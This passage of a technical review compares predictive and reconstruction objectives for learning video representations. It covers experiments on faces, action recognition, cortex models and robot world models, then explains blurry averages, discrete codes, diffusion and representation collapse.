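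Lotter and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the recurrent layer. The probe's $R^2$ for the starting angle was 0.994 on the predictive network and 0.943 on the autoencoder, and for the rotation speed it was 0.986 and 0.927. The software that generated the faces described their shape by principal components. The probe's $R^2$ was also higher on the predictive network for all four components they tested, from 0.877 against 0.834 on the first to 0.705 against 0.635 on the fourth.

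These gaps are consistent, but the probe also worked fairly well on a network with random weights, with an $R^2$ of about 0.83 in one analysis. Much of each score therefore came from the architecture rather than training. The autoencoder's representation also retained the speed at which the face was turning, although a network doesn't need that information to reproduce the last frame.

They also tested the representation on a new task. They generated 50 new faces, showed each at 12 angles, and trained a classifier to identify the person from the representation of a single still image. The classifier learned from some angles and had to recognise the faces at others. The predictive network gave the highest accuracy for every number of training angles, ahead of the matched autoencoder and three other autoencoders. One of those three learned from still videos, and the other two had no recurrent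 layer.

A second version of the predictive network was also trained to fool an adversary, a network that learned to distinguish real frames from predicted ones. This version produced sharper faces, with clear eyes and ears, but was moderately worse at identifying people, though still better than the autoencoders. Lotter and colleagues suggest that it sometimes produced a realistic face that didn't quite match the person, so more convincing predictions did not mean a better representation. They acknowledge that their worlds were highly simplified and that there are better ways to train autoencoders, such as denoising.

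### Action recognition

In the main counterexample, from the same year, Srivastava and colleagues used a recurrent encoder that read 16 frames of video and passed its final state to a decoder. The autoencoder had to output the same 16 frames in reverse order, and the future predictor the next 13. A composite network did both, with a separate decoder for each task.

They trained the networks on 300 hours of YouTube video, initialised a classifier with the encoder's weights, and trained it to recognise actions in two collections of labelled clips, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent.

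| Pretraining | UCF-101, 10 clips per class | UCF-101, full | HMDB-51, 4 clips per class | HMDB-51, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 74.5 | 25.3 | 42.8 |
| Reconstruction | 66.2 | 75.1 | 28.6 | 44.0 |
| Future prediction | 64.9 | 74.9 | 27.3 | 43.1 |
| Both | 67.0 | 75.8 | 29.1 | 44.1 |

The autoencoder beat the future predictor in every column. When each decoder also received the frame it had just generated, the autoencoder won on the small sets, and the predictor won on the full sets by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The autoencoder won six of the eight comparisons, though most margins were about a point or less.

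Srivastava and colleagues explain the result by the weakness of each target used alone. The last few frames matter most for predicting the next ones, so a predictor tends to store only those and lose much of the earlier input. A high-capacity autoencoder may instead memorise the input. They argue that the composite network can do neither, because it needs the early frames to reconstruct the input and the motion to predict the future. In support of this, the composite network also predicted the future better than the network trained only for prediction, with a squared error of 210.7 on patches of natural video, compared with 225.2.

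Their autoencoder also had a harder task than that of Lotter and colleagues, because it had to reproduce the whole sequence. If a ball moves at a constant velocity, an autoencoder can store all its positions compactly by keeping only the last one and the velocity, which are also what a predictor needs. A network can therefore learn about motion by reconstructing a sequence. If the ball changes direction several times, the autoencoder must store the whole path, while the predictor still needs only the latest position and velocity. The earlier path doesn't help predict the next frame, but it may be what distinguishes one action from another.

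The inputs weaken this counterexample. The recurrent networks received 4,096 features per frame, rather than pixels, from a network already trained to classify labelled photographs. Those features described much of what the frame showed before training on either target began, so the experiment does not show which target would have taught a network to find objects from pixels. Training the classifier also adjusted the encoder's weights, which can make up for a poor starting point when there are many labels.

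Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *"Dependency Bottleneck" in Auto-encoding Architectures*, worked from pixels and got the opposite result. They trained a small convolutional network with a 512-unit representation on 12,500 frames from UCF-50, an earlier collection of action videos with 50 classes. One copy, the autoencoder, learned to reproduce the frame, and another learned to output the frame 0.2 seconds later. A small classifier was then trained to identify the action from the representation of one random frame. It was right 29% of the time with the predictive network and 14% with the autoencoder.

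Wu and colleagues had expected the predictive network to discard more of its input during training. Instead, the statistical dependence between the input and the representation dropped in the autoencoder but not clearly in the predictive network. They speculate that such a drop may indicate a less useful representation, but they could not explain it. The study is small and reports only one accuracy for each network, both low. It also differs from Srivastava's experiment in so many ways that we can't tell which difference reversed the result.

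### Models of the visual and auditory cortex

Neuroscientists judge a representation by whether artificial units respond like real neurons. Singer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to predict the next 40 milliseconds of wildlife video from the previous 280, and a similar network to predict the next 15 milliseconds of natural sound from the previous 200. A penalty on the weights pushed each network to use few connections. The researchers compared the hidden units with published recordings from V1 and with their own recordings of 114 neurons in ferret auditory cortex.

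The predictive units matched the neurons best in their timing. Real neurons are most sensitive to very recent input, and in the auditory cortex a brief excitation typically precedes a longer inhibition. The predictive units had both properties, but the sparse coding units did not, because the most recent moments of a sound are the most informative for prediction, while reconstruction gives equal weight to its beginning and end.

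Singer and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units and the strength of the penalty. Across 55 settings, the networks that predicted sound more accurately also had units more like the ferrets' auditory neurons, with an $r^2$ of 0.8. Sparse coding models showed no such link between reconstruction error and similarity to neurons, even though Singer and colleagues favoured them by picking the sparse coding settings that best matched the neurons, while picking the predictive settings by prediction error alone. However, the two models differ in more than their target, since sparse coding has no feedforward encoder and penalises activity instead of weights. Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023) later stacked the predictive networks in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* and reproduced changes in tuning across at least two levels of the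 visual system.

Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026), in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model*, made a closer comparison. Their recurrent network had three groups of 800 units. The first group predicted the next frame of a film of natural scenes, and each higher group predicted the next activity of the group below, so the training combined future-input prediction with latent prediction. The network's predictions were better than a copy of the last frame. The study also trained a recurrent autoencoder with the same hierarchy but with an added penalty on activity.

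One test used plaids, patterns made of two overlaid gratings that move in different directions. Most V1 neurons respond to the motion of the separate gratings, while some neurons in a higher area, MT, respond to the motion of the whole pattern. In the predictive network, sensitivity to the whole pattern's motion rose from each group to the next, and the averages did not differ significantly from those in the corresponding macaque brain areas. In the autoencoder, this sensitivity hardly changed between groups.

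Another test measured surround suppression, the drop in a neuron's response when a stimulus extends beyond the area of the visual field that normally drives the neuron. The average suppression index was 37.2 in mouse V1, 55.1 in the predictive network and 84.8 in the autoencoder. The predictive network also matched the responses of three areas of mouse visual cortex to natural films more closely than the autoencoder did. In one of these areas, however, its advantage over an untrained copy of itself was not statistically significant.

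O'Reilly and colleagues tested their thalamic circuit in a simulation that learned from short films of 156 three-dimensional objects moving and rotating. The model received no labels and learned only from the difference between its predictions and the next input. Its highest layer grouped the objects by overall shape into five categories: pyramids, tall objects, round objects, boxes and wide objects. The activity for each object stayed similar across views, with an average correlation of 0.901. Thirty people judged the similarity of the objects from images as coarse as the model's input, and their judgments produced the same grouping.

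They then trained two comparison networks by backpropagation, the standard method of computing how each weight affects the loss. One had a similar architecture to the biological model. The other was PredNet, an existing video prediction network, whose settings they tuned extensively. Both learned to predict the next input, but the similarities between objects in successively higher layers did not become increasingly different from those in the input. The highest layer of the first network separated the objects into only two broad groups, and the largest distance between any two objects was 0.3, compared with 1.5 in the biological model.

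Predicting the next input was therefore not enough to produce the shape categories. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the difference to other properties of their model, such as two-way connections between layers, competition between units, and Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. When they weakened Hebbian learning by 20%, the categories became weaker, and without it the model learned nothing.

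When O'Reilly and colleagues gave the predicting layers access to the current input, the same model became an autoencoder, and the similarities among its highest-layer representations stayed much closer to those in the input. This is the cleanest of the neuroscience comparisons because only the available information changed. However, the result might not carry over to networks trained by backpropagation, because those did not form the categories even when trained to predict.

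Moving input can help even a network that reconstructs its current input and has no future target. Brucklacher, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations*, trained a predictive coding network of this kind, in Rao and Ballard's sense, on short sequences of digits and toy objects that moved, rotated or changed size. In one condition, activity carried over from each frame to the next. In the other, they reset the activity after every frame, so the network treated each frame as a separate picture.

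A linear probe then identified the object from the highest layer. For rotating toys, it was right 95.8% of the time with continuous activity and 18.3% with resets, which is no better than guessing among the five toys. For digits that moved quickly across the image, the figures were 94.6% and 12.9%, while a probe on the raw pixels reached 25%. The exception was digits that only changed size, where the probe did better on the raw pixels (100%) than on the network (91.7%).

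The network learned to represent consecutive images alike, because the activity left over from one frame was the starting point for interpreting the next. It did not learn how the objects moved, since shuffling the order of the frames within a sequence made no difference. Most of these data sets had only ten sequences. When Brucklacher and colleagues trained a larger version on up to 200 sequences and tested it on new digits, its accuracy rose above 75%.

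### Comparisons from 2026

Most of the older studies each tested one pair of small networks. Two studies from autumn 2026 control more of the differences. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, took a large autoencoder already trained to reproduce images and trained it further on videos of robots handling objects. One version learned only to reconstruct frames, while others also learned to predict something about the next frame from the current frame and the robot's action. All the versions stopped at the same reconstruction error, so that they would differ in how they arranged information rather than in how much they kept. Scardecchia and Yang then froze each encoder and trained the same world model (a network that generates future video given the robot's actions) on its representations.

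Adding future-input prediction barely changed the world model's pixel error, which fell by about 2% on familiar kinds of video and rose by about 1% on videos from other robot setups, both within the variation between training runs. Adding latent prediction reduced the error by 3% on familiar video, 14% on the other setups and 10% at the end of long generated sequences. One likely reason for the difference is that the small predictor used in training can infer the next frame's pixels even from a badly arranged representation. Latent prediction acts directly on the arrangement, because anything unpredictable in the representation raises the loss. Future-input prediction raised the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the representation's variance from 388 to 445, while latent prediction lowered it to 177.

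The version with latent prediction took about 35 times as many updates as the plain autoencoder to reach the same reconstruction error, so some of its advantage might come from the additional training. Scardecchia and Yang therefore trained several versions for 80,000 updates each, with a decoder that also received the previous frame. Latent prediction still reduced the error on unfamiliar setups by about 12% compared with reconstruction alone, but it was slightly worse on familiar video.

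They also ran a simple test of why reconstruction can fail. Each observation had 102 numbers. Two were a signal that moved predictably with the chosen action, and the other 100 were random noise, redrawn at every step. All had about the same variance, so encoding a signal number reduced an autoencoder's error about as much as encoding a noise number. The autoencoder recovered the signal well only when its representation was nearly as large as the observation. A network trained to pick out the correct next representation from alternatives kept the signal and discarded nearly all the noise. A network trained on both tasks, with a representation of 100 numbers, reconstructed almost as well as the autoencoder, and its next representation was almost 50 times easier to predict.

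Kosova and Croce (2026), in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, trained two identical encoders of 4.9 million weights on video of a simulated two-legged walker. One was trained as an autoencoder. The other was trained to predict latent representations of hidden blocks of the clip, which were not limited to later frames. Both encoders described each eight-frame clip with 196 codes, each chosen from 91,125 possibilities. This bottleneck limited each representation to about 3,200 bits.

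The autoencoder kept more information about the walker than the predictive encoder did. A linear probe for the walker's 24 physical quantities, including the angles and velocities of its limbs, reached an $R^2$ of 0.78 on the autoencoder and 0.47 on the predictive encoder. The autoencoder also scored higher on the action the walker had taken, with 0.44 against 0.23, and slightly higher when a further network predicted the next representation.

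The predictive encoder did better when that further network had to predict many steps from its own earlier predictions. Kosova and Croce divided the network's error on this task by its one-step error, which is the error it made when it received the true representation at every step. Averaged over 47 steps, the ratio was 6.5 for the predictive encoder and 8.0 for the autoencoder. Some of this gap may come from the way they calculated the ratio, because the one-step error they divided by was about a tenth higher for the predictive encoder. The predictive representation also changed less when they added noise to the images, and its code for a given moment depended much more on the preceding frames.

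Kosova and Croce used one small environment, and they do not establish that resistance to noise causes the slower growth of errors. They also describe two broader comparisons from 2026. Yeom and colleagues found that most of the benefit for identifying a robot's actions came simply from training on video, and that prediction added a modest further gain. Nilaksh and colleagues found that reconstruction-based models gave more accurate pixels but worse planning. Both studies compared existing models that also differed in architecture and training data.

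### Why the results disagree

| Study | Test | Prediction | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotter and colleagues | Rotation speed of a face ($R^2$) | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Actions, ten labelled clips per class | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Actions, from one frame | 29% | 14% |
| O'Reilly and colleagues | Shape categories in the highest layer | clear | weak |
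| Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues | Surround suppression (37.2 in mouse V1) | 55.1 | 84.8 |
| Scardecchia and Yang | Video error on unfamiliar robot setups (lower is better) | 34.2 with future-input prediction added, 29.1 with latent prediction added | 33.9 |
| Kosova and Croce | Physical state of a walker ($R^2$) | 0.47 (latent) | 0.78 |
| Kosova and Croce | Growth of error over many steps (lower is better) | 6.5 (latent) | 8.0 |

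Much of the disagreement depends on whether the test requires information that the training target also required. Predicting the next view of a turning face requires information about how fast it is turning, and reconstructing the current view of a walker requires the positions of the limbs. Reconstructing a whole clip probably helped with recognising actions because, unlike reconstructing one frame, it requires information from the early frames.

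Capacity matters because a network with enough of it can encode everything in its input. When the bottleneck is tight, whether the network encodes the signal depends on what else the input contains. In Scardecchia and Yang's test, the 100 noisy numbers crowded out the signal. In Kosova and Croce's videos, the walker was probably the main source of change, so the autoencoder could use much of its limited capacity for the walker's state.

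Nearly all of these experiments used a short prediction horizon. Scardecchia and Yang's networks predicted only the next frame, which may be another reason that future-input prediction added so little. Srivastava's predictor output 13 frames, but at almost 30 frames per second that is less than half a second. Singer and colleagues found little change in their auditory units when they varied the horizon, but they tested only up to 45 milliseconds and without a matching autoencoder. It is therefore unclear whether a longer horizon would have widened the gap.

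The same two networks can rank in opposite order on different kinds of test, as they did for Kosova and Croce. Keeping information helps a representation do well on a linear probe, but when predicting many steps ahead, it helps to leave out details that would add errors. O'Reilly and colleagues avoided probes for a related reason. In preliminary work, they found that a probe could extract many features from a layer whether or not its activity was organised around them, so the probe hardly distinguished between layers that differed sharply in which objects they represented as similar.

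## Uncertain futures and unpredictable detail

In most of the comparisons above, the past nearly determined the next frame. The faces kept turning at the same speed, and several of the robot models received the robot's action as an input. Ordinary video is less predictable. A pedestrian at a junction may turn either way, and nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. A network that predicts raw pixels must still output a value for every pixel, including those the past doesn't determine.

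### The average of the possible futures

Suppose the white ball sits in the middle of the frame and then jumps left or right with equal probability, far enough that the two possible places don't overlap. Let $Y$ be the next frame, $m$ its average given the past, and $g$ the network's output. Then

$$E\lVert Y - g \rVert^2 = E\lVert Y - m \rVert^2 + \lVert m - g \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right-hand side does not depend on the output, so the loss is lowest when $g = m$. In this average frame, the twelve pixels on the left and the twelve on the right all have the value 0.5. The best prediction is therefore two half-bright balls, although no real frame contains them.

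| Output | Loss if the ball goes left | Loss if it goes right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White ball on the left | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| All black | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two half-bright balls | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the ball is equally likely to end up in any of several places, drawing it sharply in one of them gives no lower expected loss than leaving it out. With $n$ such places, the best output has a ball of brightness $1/n$ in each and a loss of $12(1 - 1/n)$, which is only $12/n$ below that of a black frame. This difference is 1.5 for eight places and shrinks as $n$ grows, so the network gains less from representing the ball when its future is more uncertain.

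Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, make the same argument for a single pixel with two equally likely values. They note that absolute error reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the best output is then the median. In the ball example, the median of every pixel is 0 when the ball has three or more equally likely places, so absolute error favours a black frame.

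*Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues, 2017) tested this with short videos in which a coloured shape starts in the centre and moves in one of eight directions. A network can identify the shape, size and colour from the first frame, but not the direction. A network trained with squared error predicted the average of all the possibilities.

A network whose output is blurred can still have learned a good representation. In the ball example, the brightness of each pixel equals the probability that the ball will cover it, and the network needs the ball's present position to work that out. But the average does not show that the ball will be in only one of the two places. If there were two balls, one in each place, and each appeared independently half of the time, the average frame would be the same, so training with squared error does not push the network to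 represent the difference. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) reports that networks with a single output also merge possible futures when they predict image features instead of pixels.

### Detail that dominates the loss

Fine detail can contribute more to the error than the ball does, as the flickering lamp did for an autoencoder. Suppose there is a tree behind the ball, with leaves that fill half the frame, or 2,048 pixels, and vary in brightness with a standard deviation of 0.2. Predicting a flat grey for the tree gives a squared error of $2048 \times 0.2^2 \approx 82$, compared with 12 for leaving out the ball. As long as the leaves stay still, a network with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by representing them than by representing the ball.

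If the wind moves the leaves unpredictably, the best prediction is flat grey. A sharp, realistic tree with its leaves in the wrong places has a loss of about 164, twice that of flat grey, because the variation in the prediction adds to the variation in the target. Like the noise in the earlier bottleneck example, such leaves add a constant to the loss and don't take capacity away from the ball, although they make the gradients noisier.

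Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, compared the parts of an image that matter for pixel error with those that matter for recognition. They removed some of the principal components from every image in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects, before training a classifier. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom components, which explain 20%.

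In natural photographs, the top components mostly describe broad areas of light and colour, while the lower ones describe edges and fine patterns. Here the broad areas dominated the error, and the classifier did better with the finer detail. This complicates the usual criticism that pixel losses waste capacity on texture.

Balestriero and LeCun also found that autoencoders learn the top components first. In a linear network, this happens because each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a direction of variance $v$ by $1 - \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. If $\gamma v = 0.5$, ten steps reduce the error to a thousandth. A direction with a hundredth of that variance needs about 1,400 steps for the same reduction. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the network has learned the features needed for classification.

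Even the final error is a poor guide to the quality of the representation. On ten categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun obtained the better ones by adding a classification loss during training, which had no visible effect on the reconstructions.

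The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew as the pictures became more realistic and the number of categories increased. Masking reduced it on some data sets, but most forms of masking made it worse on simple images of digits. For linear networks, adding Gaussian noise to the input provably does not change how useful the representation is.

These experiments reconstruct a present image, but part of the result also applies to predicting a later one. As the bottleneck example showed, prediction gives less weight to whatever is hard to predict. It still gives a faint object less weight than a bright background.

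### When reconstruction is the better choice

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods and shows when each is preferable. One reconstructs an image from an altered copy. The other, joint embedding, is a relative of latent prediction that trains the encoder to represent two altered copies of an image alike, with a constraint on the representations to prevent collapse.

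In their linear model, each method keeps the components with the highest scores. For a component with variance $v$, to which the alterations add variance $c$, their formulas reduce to

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v + c} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v + c}$$

The joint-embedding score is the share of the variance that comes from the image rather than from the alterations. The reconstruction score is that share multiplied by $v$, so it favors large components.

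If a signal has variance 1 and the alterations add variance 0.1 to it, its score is 0.91 under both methods. For irrelevant noise with variance 9 to score lower than that, the alterations must add variance of more than 0.9 to the noise under joint embedding, but more than 80 under reconstruction. If the noise has variance 0.25, reconstruction drops it without any alteration, while joint embedding still needs a little. In this two-component case, the two methods need the same amount of alteration when the noise and the signal have equal variance. Joint embedding needs less when the noise has more variance than the signal, and reconstruction needs less when it has less.

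Joint embedding therefore has its own weakness, because someone has to choose alterations that disturb the irrelevant parts of the image. Van Assel and colleagues prove that more data can make up for badly chosen alterations in training with labels, but not in training without them. They recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and little is known about good alterations, and joint embedding otherwise. In video, the passage of time provides some of these alterations, because some noise changes between frames, but it does not alter a static background.

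They also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur or pixelation. As the corruption went from mild to severe, the accuracy of a linear probe fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding methods. This agrees with the theory, but the networks differed in more than their targets. For example, one of the joint-embedding networks had a different architecture.

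In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) reply that a narrow code may cause some of reconstruction's failures. They mixed a signal of four numbers and a distractor of four numbers into observations of 20 numbers, and trained networks with a code of four numbers. As the distractor grew stronger, a variational autoencoder's representation lost the signal almost completely and did worse than a random encoder's, while latent prediction kept the signal.

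However, ordinary principal component analysis still kept the signal in its next four components after the first four, and a linear probe recovered it better from there than from the latent-prediction network. Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder with a wider code and a trainable gate that selects four of its features for predicting the next step. It matched or beat latent prediction on this task, except that it had trouble when there was no distractor. The system is linear and tiny, and its designers knew the number of signal variables. Still, it shows that reconstruction can keep a weak signal if the code also has room for the strong distractor, and that predictability can then be used to pick out the signal.

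### Why words are easier

Elman's experiment also used squared error, but averaging did no harm there because each word's code was a list with a single 1. If the next word is "dog" 30% of the time and "cat" 70% of the time, the average of the codes has 0.3 in one position and 0.7 in another, which is the full probability distribution.

Modern language models directly output a list of probabilities, one for each entry in a finite vocabulary. Their loss is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With two equally likely words, the lowest possible average loss is one bit, and the model reaches it by giving each word a probability of 0.5, without having to produce something halfway between them.

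A network cannot list a probability for every possible frame, because a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels can take $2^{4096}$ forms, or about $10^{1233}$. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 words, but a language model needs only 20 lists of 50,000 probabilities, because it predicts each word from the ones before it. A network can predict pixels one at a time in the same way, but then it can predict each pixel mostly from its neighbours, as it could with patches.

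Text also contains less irrelevant detail than video, where a frame includes every visible leaf. The word "dog" is the same token in any handwriting because the people who built the vocabulary had already left handwriting out.

### Discrete codes for video

Ranzato, Szlam and colleagues (2014), in *Video (language) modeling*, first tried predicting pixel values directly, but the error was only 20% lower than that of copying the last frame. They then cut grey frames into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, sorted the patches into a vocabulary of 10,000 clusters, and replaced each patch with the number of its nearest cluster. A network predicted the probability of each cluster for the next patch.

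The best model's uncertainty about the next patch was equivalent to choosing among about 15 equally likely codes. It also learned similar representations for similar-looking patches, although the code numbers contain no information about similarity. But much of what it learned was that patches tend to stay the same over time. Still videos were very easy for it to predict, and its uncertainty was almost the same for videos played forwards (12.2 codes) and backwards (12.3).

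Rounding each patch to its nearest cluster loses detail, so even perfect predictions of the codes would give an average pixel error of 8.9 on a scale of 0 to 255. The full model's error was 15.1. A smaller vocabulary makes prediction easier but loses more detail. The clusters also group patches by pixel values, so a faint but important object can disappear before training starts. Later models such as *VideoGPT* (2021) learn the codes with a neural network and use a transformer to predict them.

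### Adversarial losses

Mathieu and colleagues still predicted raw pixels but added an adversarial discriminator, like the one in the experiment with turning faces. The predictor's loss rises when the discriminator can distinguish a predicted frame from a real one. This penalises a frame with two half-bright balls, which is easy to recognise as a prediction, more than a frame with one sharp ball on one side or the other.

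The test covered the moving parts of 378 videos and used a logarithmic score based on squared error, where higher is better. Copying the last frame scored 28.6, while the network trained with squared error alone scored 27.6. The network with the discriminator scored 30.6, and the best version, which also had a penalty on blurred edges, scored 32.0.

Averaging alone can't explain these scores, because the true average would have the lowest squared error and so could not score worse than a copy. The network must also have learned the average badly or transferred poorly to the test videos, which came from a different collection. The versions with a discriminator also received extra training on larger patches.

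A discriminator makes the output plausible, but it does not make the network represent several futures. Mathieu and colleagues' predictor still gave one output for each past, and adding random noise to its input made no difference. A sharper output also does not guarantee a better representation, as the experiment with faces showed.

### Random latent variables

Another remedy is to give the decoder a random code, $z$, that represents what the past doesn't determine about the future. During training, a separate network computes $z$ from the whole clip, including the future, and a penalty limits how much information $z$ can carry, as in a variational autoencoder. For the ball that jumps left or right, one bit is enough to reduce the pixel loss from 6 to 0. After training, the future isn't available, so we draw $z$ at random, and different values give different predictions.

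This deliberately leaks part of the answer. Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that the leak is necessary. When they computed $z$ from past frames alone, it contained nothing new and the decoder ignored it. With ordinary training, the decoder often ignored $z$ even when it came from the whole clip, so they trained in three stages and introduced the penalty last. On the moving shapes, the model then produced different directions on different draws but still sometimes blended two of them.

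Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, train another network to predict from the past how uncertain $z$ is. For example, the network can learn that a bouncing ball's path is predictable except when the ball hits something. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018) points out that such models still treat pixels as independent once $z$ is fixed, which tends to leave some blur, and adds an adversarial loss to sharpen the result.

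Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Representation Learning with Stochastic Frame Prediction*, tested whether a random latent variable improves the representation as well as the predicted images. They trained networks on pairs of video frames 4 to 48 frames apart. They then marked objects in the first frame of a new video and used the frozen representation to find the same objects in later frames. The version with the random latent variable scored 60.1, compared with 54.4 for an otherwise similar network that made a single prediction. Both were also trained to fill in masked patches. A masked autoencoder without future prediction scored 53.5, so predicting the future added little unless the network could represent more than one possible future.

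The design of $z$ mattered as much as its presence. Replacing the set of discrete choices with Gaussian variables gave a score of only 54.1. Making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the score to 56.1, and making it ten times weaker reduced it to 59.1.

### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion, the method behind some of the robot controllers described earlier, can also generate frames. *Orbis* (2025), a driving model, uses a close relative called flow matching. Training mixes the true next frame $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

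$$x^\tau = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau\varepsilon$$

The network receives $x^\tau$, the noise level $\tau$ and the past frames, and is trained to predict $\varepsilon - x$ under a squared-error loss. To generate a frame, we start from pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and repeatedly subtract a small multiple of the network's output, lowering $\tau$ each time until it reaches 0.

Squared error still produces an average, but only over the futures that fit the noisy frame. Suppose the next frame is a single number, the ball's displacement, which is $+3$ or $-3$ with equal probability. At $\tau = 1$ the input is pure noise, so the best estimate of $x$ is 0. At $\tau = 0.9$, an input of 1 makes $+3$ slightly more likely, and the best estimate is about 1.1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the same input gives almost exactly 3. As $\tau$ falls, the estimate moves from the average to one of the two futures, and the starting noise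 determines which one.

The noisy target creates a new shortcut, because when $\tau$ is small the target is almost visible in the input and the network hardly needs its representation of the past. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the decoder's design matters for this reason. When they let the decoder combine information from different parts of the noisy target, which makes the task easier, accuracy at recognising actions dropped from 58.7% to 54.2%.

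### Can enough capacity make up for detail?

A network that correctly predicts the whole distribution of the next frame must account for the ball as well as the leaves, so perhaps a network should simply model everything. Balestriero and LeCun partly agree, writing that a large enough autoencoder can include the features useful for perception, and will do so by the end of training, though the capacity it needs grows with the resolution and the complexity of the background.

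The necessary capacity may be large. The ball can be in 3,721 places, so its position takes about 12 bits, while the leaves take 2,048 bits if they take one per pixel. Measuring in bits removes the advantage of bright objects over faint ones, but details that cover many pixels keep their advantage over those that cover few. The autoencoders with equal error but unequal accuracy also showed that a code can contain the ball's position without making it easy to read. Large video generators are the natural place to test the argument because they model all this detail with very large capacity.

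In smaller experiments, pixel targets have done worse than feature targets but have still been useful. Yao and colleagues reached 72.3% on action recognition by training a network to predict the next frame's features, as computed by a pretrained image network. The same network reached 56.1% when it predicted the frame's pixels instead. Some of that gap comes from what the image network had already learned, but using features from a slowly updated copy of the network being trained still gave 67.5%. Adding a flow-based pixel decoder to the feature target raised the score for labelling each part of an image from 42.8 to 45.1, so some of the pixel detail was useful.

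Li, Jin and colleagues got 62.4% with pixels as the target of a flow model, close to the 63.8% they got with compressed image codes. The pixels may have contributed very little, because the model also had a latent-prediction loss, and a version with that loss and no generative target reached 61.9%. The pixel result is therefore weak evidence that single-valued prediction was the main problem with pixels. Flow matching with compressed codes and no latent prediction reached 61.1%, which is better evidence that a generative target can produce good features by itself.

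It did so only when most of the past was hidden. A simplified version of the model reached 58.7% accuracy when Li, Jin and colleagues masked parts of the earlier frames and 14.7% when they didn't. They attribute the drop to the model copying from the previous frame.

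## Predicting representations instead of inputs, and the return of collapse

A network that predicts pixels has to output values for every detail of a scene, including each leaf on a tree. In latent prediction, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and the target, so it can omit details like the leaves. But the loss doesn't prevent it from also omitting important objects, such as a ball.

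Raw target frames come from the camera, so changing the network's weights can't make them easier to predict. The best constant guess is the average frame, and its loss equals the total variance of the input, which is about 12 on the ball video. In latent prediction, however, an encoder and predictor that both output zero for every frame have a loss of exactly 0 on any video.

The loss can also fall without complete collapse. If the predictor is linear and the encoder's output shrinks to a tenth of its size, the loss falls to a hundredth of its value, although the representation carries the same information. A lower loss can therefore mean that the network predicts better or only that its target has become smaller. Comparing the loss with the variance of the representation distinguishes the two cases.

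### Complete and partial collapse

In complete collapse, the encoder gives the same output for every input. In partial collapse, its output varies along only a few dimensions. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls the partial form "dimensional collapse".

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, measure it by the effective rank. Let $s_i$ be the singular values of a set of representations, which describe how widely they spread along each of their main directions, and let $q_i$ be each one's share of the total. Then

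$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

A representation with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If the singular values are instead 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank falls to about 2.2, even though the representation still varies along all four directions.

### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski dealt with this problem in *Slow Feature Analysis* (2002), a method that looks for features of a signal that change as slowly as possible. For a feature $y_j$ computed from the input at each moment, it minimises the average of $\dot{y}_j^2$, the squared rate of change. A constant feature would bring this average to zero, so the method requires each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out constants and stops the method from shrinking the feature. The features must also be uncorrelated with one another, because otherwise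 the second would repeat the first.

Their introductory example has two inputs, $x_1 = \sin t + \cos^2(11t)$ and $x_2 = \cos(11t)$. Both vary quickly, but $x_1 - x_2^2 = \sin t$ varies slowly. To find this feature, the method first adds squares and products of the inputs to the list of candidates. It then whitens the candidates, which means rescaling and rotating them so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Every direction of length 1 now satisfies the variance constraint, so the method picks the one in which the signal changes least, and gets $\sqrt{2}\sin t$.

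Slow feature analysis amounts to latent prediction with a predictor that copies the present representation. Copying predicts pixels badly when the ball moves, but here the encoder learns features for which copying is nearly right.

### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed latent prediction as the basis for machines that learn how the world works. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one encoder represents the context, such as the past or the visible part of an image, and another represents the target. A predictor estimates the target's representation from the context's. The predictor can also receive an action or the position of the hidden part. Meta's V-JEPA models apply this design to video.

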